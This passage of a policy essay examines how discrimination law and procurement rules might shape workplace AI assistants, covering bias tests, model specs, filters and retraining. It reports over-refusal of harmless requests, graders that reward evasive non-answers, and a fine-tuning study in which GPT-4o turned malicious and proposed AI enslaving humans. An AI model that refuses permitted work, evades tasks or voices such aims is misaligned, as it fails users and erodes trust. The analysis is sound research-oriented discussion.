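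In June the Pentagon had reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in mid-November, and until the court acts the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 Act.

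### What a government may prefer as a buyer

A government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government fund family planning services on condition that the funded projects did not counsel patients about abortion, because the government was only deciding what to pay for. An agency can similarly ask for an AI assistant that writes plain letters and offers no opinions about race. Even Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor it liked.

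The government's freedom to set contract terms ends when it uses its money to control speech outside the work it is buying. Congress had required groups that received HIV funding to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it governed what the groups professed to believe, not just what they did with the money.

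The "woke AI" order falls somewhere between these cases. It concerns products that agencies buy, and it states that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. But it also covers how developers train models, so a developer that sells everyone the same model would have to change it for everyone. A vendor could avoid this by making a separate government version, as Anthropic did, though smaller vendors may not be able to afford one. The order's reference to DEI is a further problem because it singles out one side's ideas. A law that did this to private employers would probably fail, as Florida's training law did, but courts give the government more room when it chooses a product. No court appears to have ruled on the order, and Lin left the question of viewpoint discrimination open.

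A government also may not punish a supplier for its opinions. Keen Umbehr collected rubbish for a Kansas county and often criticised its commissioners, who ended his contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from retaliation for their speech, although a court must weigh that speech against the government's interests as a customer. Lin thought the measures against Anthropic went beyond the decisions a customer makes, because Hegseth had told other companies to stop dealing with it even on work unrelated to the military. She said the government would lose even under the contractor test, which is more lenient towards the government.

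The outcome of such a case can therefore depend on motive. Suppose a state agency cancels its contract for an AI assistant a week after the vendor's chief executive criticises the governor. The vendor would have to show that the criticism was a substantial reason for the cancellation. The agency could still win by proving that it would have cancelled anyway. For instance, it could produce chat logs of the assistant mocking the agency's Muslim staff and records showing that the vendor failed to correct it.

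## How vendors might change their models

If the insurance company convinces its vendor that the jokes are a serious problem, the vendor can respond in ways that range from adding a sentence to the manual to retraining the model. The cheapest responses leave the model unchanged and don't help people who use it outside work.

| Response | What changes in the model | Who bears the cost | Effect on consumers |
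|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Nothing | Employees, who still get the jokes | None |
| Settings for employers | Nothing, only its instructions | Vendor builds them, employers test them | None |
| Output filter | Nothing, but some replies never arrive | Vendor runs it, users lose some good replies | Only if the vendor filters everyone |
| Workplace version | A separate copy gets its own instructions or training | Vendor, then business customers through the price | None at first |
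| New written rules | Nothing until the vendor trains on them | Vendor | Usually the same rules |
| Retraining | The weights | Vendor | The same change, if they use the same model |

A disclaimer warning users that the assistant may produce offensive text might help the vendor in a negligence suit, as OpenAI's warnings about errors did in *Walters*. It could slightly hurt the employer, because a company that has read the warning would find it harder to argue that it had no reason to expect such text.

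The vendor could do more by offering a setting that adds a tested instruction to the system prompt, such as not to comment on users' personal traits. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two co-authors found that users see a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and that a small change to the prompt makes many models more neutral and more trusted. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) also describes the system prompt as making a substantial difference but as "not a foolproof method".

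A workplace version would let the vendor keep an irreverent assistant for consumers and sell a more formal one to employers. The vendor would have to tune and test two products each time it released a new model. If that cost $200,000 per release, four releases a year would cost $800,000, or $800 for each of 1,000 business customers. That is about 0.2% of the insurance company's $360,000 contract. But the claims handler might still get jokes about Islam when she used the consumer version at home.

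Retraining would teach the model itself to move the calls and leave her faith alone. Other customers would get the change when they moved to the new model, but not while they stayed on a fixed older version.

### How vendors test for political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025. The tests show that vendors can measure bias in their models when they want to, but that they can also miss things.

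OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from an angry liberal question to an angry conservative one. Another model grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, and looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political views
- amplifying them
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
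- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for political bias than its earlier models, although the most biased earlier model scored only 0.138. The models were close to objective on calm questions and moderately biased on emotional ones, and angry liberal questions affected them most. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 real ChatGPT replies showed any political bias. At that rate, the insurance company would get fewer than 1,000 biased replies a year out of ten million. But most requests are not political, so the rate among political ones must be higher.

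Anthropic tested models with 1,350 pairs of requests. In each pair, the two requests took opposite sides of the same issue, for example by asking for an essay in favour of each party's healthcare policy. A model scored well on even-handedness if it gave both sides similar depth and evidence. Anthropic also measured how often models acknowledged opposing views and how often they refused:

| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledges opposing views | Refuses |
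|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness and GPT-5 scored 89%. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

Each company used its own model as the grader, so the grades may be biased in that company's favour. Anthropic checked this by having GPT-5 grade some of the same answers. GPT-5's grades for even-handedness matched those of Anthropic's grader 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. This makes a crude bias of that kind less likely, but both models could still miss the same problems.

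A more serious problem for the insurance company is that both tests use requests about politics or contested social questions. They would miss what happened to the handler's white colleague, who asked for a letter about a burglary and got advice about his privilege. Anthropic tells Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, so a better test of that rule would use thousands of routine office requests and count how often politics appears in the replies.

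A good score on politics also says little about abuse. Grok 4 got its 96% four months after the Grok chatbot praised Hitler.

An employer's own configuration can also affect how a model behaves. Anthropic tested Claude with the system prompt from its consumer website, but businesses that build their own products on Claude can configure it to express other values, within Anthropic's usage policy. An insurer that built its own assistant on Claude would get the effects of Claude's training but would have to write its own prompt, so the assistant might score differently from the version Anthropic tested.

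### Whether buyers or the law prompted the tests

The timing suggests political pressure. President Trump signed his order on "woke AI" in July 2025, OpenAI published its test in October and Anthropic followed in November. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's announcement to the administration's campaign. In December the White House budget office told agencies they could ask vendors for the methods and results of bias tests. By then both companies could supply them.

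The companies gave other reasons. OpenAI wrote that people can use ChatGPT to explore ideas only if they trust it to be objective. Anthropic wrote that a model which favours one side fails to respect its users' independence, and that it wanted people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. Neither company mentioned the order or discrimination law in its announcement.

Anthropic's account also includes dates that suggest the order was not the original cause. Since early 2024 the company had trained Claude on traits such as discussing politics objectively, and since February 2025 it had reported political bias results for each new model. The order may still have affected how much Anthropic published and when. Federal contracts are valuable, and a company that depends on them has little reason to say publicly that it changed its product under pressure.

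Copyright is a clearer example of legal risk affecting how a vendor trains a model. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said that Microsoft had trained its first reasoning model on "clean and commercially licensed data", according to TechRadar. Gizmodo accused Microsoft of exploiting legal fears to sell a new model to businesses. Authors can sue a developer directly for copying their books, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case. No vendor faces comparable costs when its model makes jokes about users' religion. If vendors did, they might also advertise that they test their models for workplace harassment.

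### Written rules at OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's public rulebook, the Model Spec, covers how a model treats its user, in this case the handler. Under the February 2025 version, models were not supposed to produce hateful content aimed at protected groups, gratuitously abuse or harass the user, or change their attitude or willingness to help because of someone's protected traits. They could still deliver a playful roast if the user asked for one. An unrequested joke about Friday prayers would have broken these rules, even though a single joke would not break Title VII.

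OpenAI reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them "philosophically and practically similar", so the earlier protections probably survive in some form.

Two additions to OpenAI's Model Spec would help the handler. Care now includes following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and jokes about a colleague's faith break the norms of most offices. The new Spec also covers the use of context such as past chats and stored memories. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should use what it knows about someone to adapt its answers, but should not overgeneralise from it or reveal private information.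 If a model following this guidance had a note that the handler is Muslim, it could use the note when helping her plan her Fridays, but would have no reason to mention her religion in a letter about a burst pipe.

Mowshowitz also criticises OpenAI for dropping passages on kindness, curiosity and love of humanity. OpenAI said it was retiring style guidance, but he thinks these qualities are more than style. The handler might agree with him, since a model can avoid every listed form of abuse and still be cold to her.

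Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the Spec's rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. This suits an employer that wants a formal assistant, but an employer could also ask for an irreverent one, within OpenAI's limits, and would then be responsible for the result.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, has a different main concern, which is human control. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) describes it as reflecting a growing worry in the industry about control of future AI. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of Microsoft's models from 2027. Human control would not by itself solve the handler's problem,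 because a model that shuts down whenever anyone asks could still mock her religion while it is running.

The two documents also differ in scope. Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that Microsoft's code applies to the models the company develops but not to other companies' models that it hosts. An insurer that buys an assistant from Microsoft therefore needs to know who made the model inside it. Business customers must also follow a separate document, the *Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct*, when using Microsoft's AI services.

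In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI attributes its rewrite to the growing capability of its models. It argues that models which take more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI does not cite discrimination law as a reason, although that law may have influenced the older rules on protected groups, since "protected" is a term used in it.

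Written rules change a model's behaviour only as far as training gets the model to follow them. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models from six developers against their makers' published rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. The insurance company would therefore still have to test the assistant for itself.

### What a stricter filter costs

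Filters and cautious training can make a model refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. In *OR-Bench*, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on toxic requests and on harmless ones that look dangerous. Models that refused more of the toxic requests usually refused more of the harmless ones too, with a correlation of nearly 0.9.

Better engineering can reduce the problem. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes filters for Claude that blocked attempts to get information about chemical weapons and similar dangers, while raising refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. A version that Anthropic described in January 2026 refused only 0.05% of ordinary requests.

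The insurance company gets ten million replies a year, so an extra 0.38% would mean 38,000 needless refusals. If each wasted five minutes of an employee's time, at $50 an hour, the company would lose about $158,000, or five times the $30,500 it could expect to lose by ignoring the handler. At 0.05%, it would lose about $21,000, so the filter would be worth having if nothing cheaper worked.

A filter for religious abuse could easily do worse than either of these, because insurance letters mention religion far more often than nerve gas. People whose work or faith brings up religion would be the most likely to lose useful replies. A Muslim handler whose scheduling requests kept failing would no longer be insulted but would get worse service.

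### What retraining can miss

Retraining avoids blocked replies, but the vendor has to know what to train against. It would probably start with visible insults, because customers complain about those. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai et al., 2025) shows why that might not be enough.

Researchers had eight models match names with words or make small decisions about invented people. The models do well on ordinary bias tests that ask for opinions, such as whether women are bad at science, but on these tasks they showed widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They were more likely to suggest people with Arabic, African, Asian or Hispanic names for clerical work and people with white-sounding names as supervisors. They also tended to suggest inviting Jewish friends to a religious service and Christian friends to a party.

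The method makes models choose between groups, which an office assistant seldom has to do, and the models tested were older than those on sale now. But the results show that a model can learn to avoid certain statements and still keep the association behind them. If the vendor removes the jokes and the assistant then drafts slightly less ambitious career goals for Muslim staff, the handler will find the difference much harder to notice or prove. She could screenshot a joke, but she would need to compare hundreds of replies to show that her career advice was worse than a colleague's.

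### Side effects of narrow training

Retraining can also affect behaviour that the vendor did not mean to change. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it wrote insecure code without warning the user. The retrained model then gave malicious or disturbing answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. In some answers, it proposed that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to those questions.

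The effect depended on what the examples implied about the model's motives. The model did not turn malicious when it was retrained on the same insecure code but with requests that said the code was for a computer security class.

The experiment suggests that a model can draw a broad lesson from narrow examples, though it doesn't predict what would happen at the insurance company's supplier, since no vendor would deliberately train its assistant to harm users. If the vendor trained the assistant on thousands of replies that avoid mentioning Islam, the assistant might learn to leave users' religion alone, or it might learn that Islam is a dangerous subject and start giving vague answers about mosque insurance. Including examples in which it discusses Islam competently when the work requires it would make the second outcome less likely.

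The vendor therefore has to test far more than the fault it set out to fix. At a cent per reply, testing 10,000 replies in each of 100 areas would cost only $10,000. Choosing the areas is harder, because few people before this experiment would have thought to check whether training a model on bad code changed its replies about humanity.

### Respectful models or evasive ones

Some people would expect liability to make vendors build models that treat users with respect, because that is the most direct way to avoid harassing them. Others would expect vendors to build evasive models tuned to avoid complaints. This second view applies Volokh's worry about censorship by employers to vendors.

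A vendor that thought only about lawsuits would keep its assistant quiet about religion and accept some useless replies. The handler can bring a claim over repeated jokes about her faith, but an employee whose assistant gives everyone bland, unhelpful answers has no claim. If the bland answers go mainly to Muslim staff, they might have a disparate-impact claim, but it would be worth little.

Customers, however, give vendors a reason to limit refusals, because they don't want to pay for an assistant that won't write about a damaged mosque. OpenAI counts unjustified political refusals as a form of bias, and Anthropic publishes its refusal rates alongside its scores for even-handedness. These measures make an evasive model look worse, at least when it refuses openly.

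A polite non-answer is harder to catch. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as a grader, sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one of them looked helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. It lists this among the reasons graders differed on Llama 4. A vendor that trained its model against such a grader would reward evasive replies and count them as fair.

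How vendors fix their models probably matters more than whether they are liable. A filter added after a complaint can only remove text, so it tends to make the model's answers evasive. Retraining can teach a model to do the task without the insult, but it costs more, and the law currently gives vendors little reason to pay for it. If discrimination law affects workplace assistants in the next few years, it will more likely make them somewhat more cautious about religion and race than more polite in general.

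An experiment could show which prediction is right. Researchers would write 10,000 office requests in which a protected characteristic matters to the work, such as moving calls around Friday prayers or summarising a complaint of racism. They would match each with a similar request without one, such as moving calls around football practice. They would send both sets to the assistant before and after the vendor's change. People who did not know which version had written each reply would judge whether it was insulting and whether it did the job.

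Suppose the assistant initially makes 71 jokes in the first set, as the handler's rate would predict, and completes 9,900 of the tasks. If it later makes two jokes and completes 9,890 tasks, it has become more respectful. If it makes two jokes but completes only 9,300, the vendor has prevented 69 insults but caused 600 more tasks to fail. The matched requests would show whether the assistant had become less useful in general or only when religion or race came up.

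To find out whether the law caused the change, researchers could run the same test on the vendor's consumer product. Suppose a court held an employer liable for an assistant's jokes. If several vendors' workplace assistants became more careful within a few months while their consumer versions stayed the same, legal pressure would be a likely explanation. If both versions became more careful when a new model came out, better training in general would explain the change just as well.
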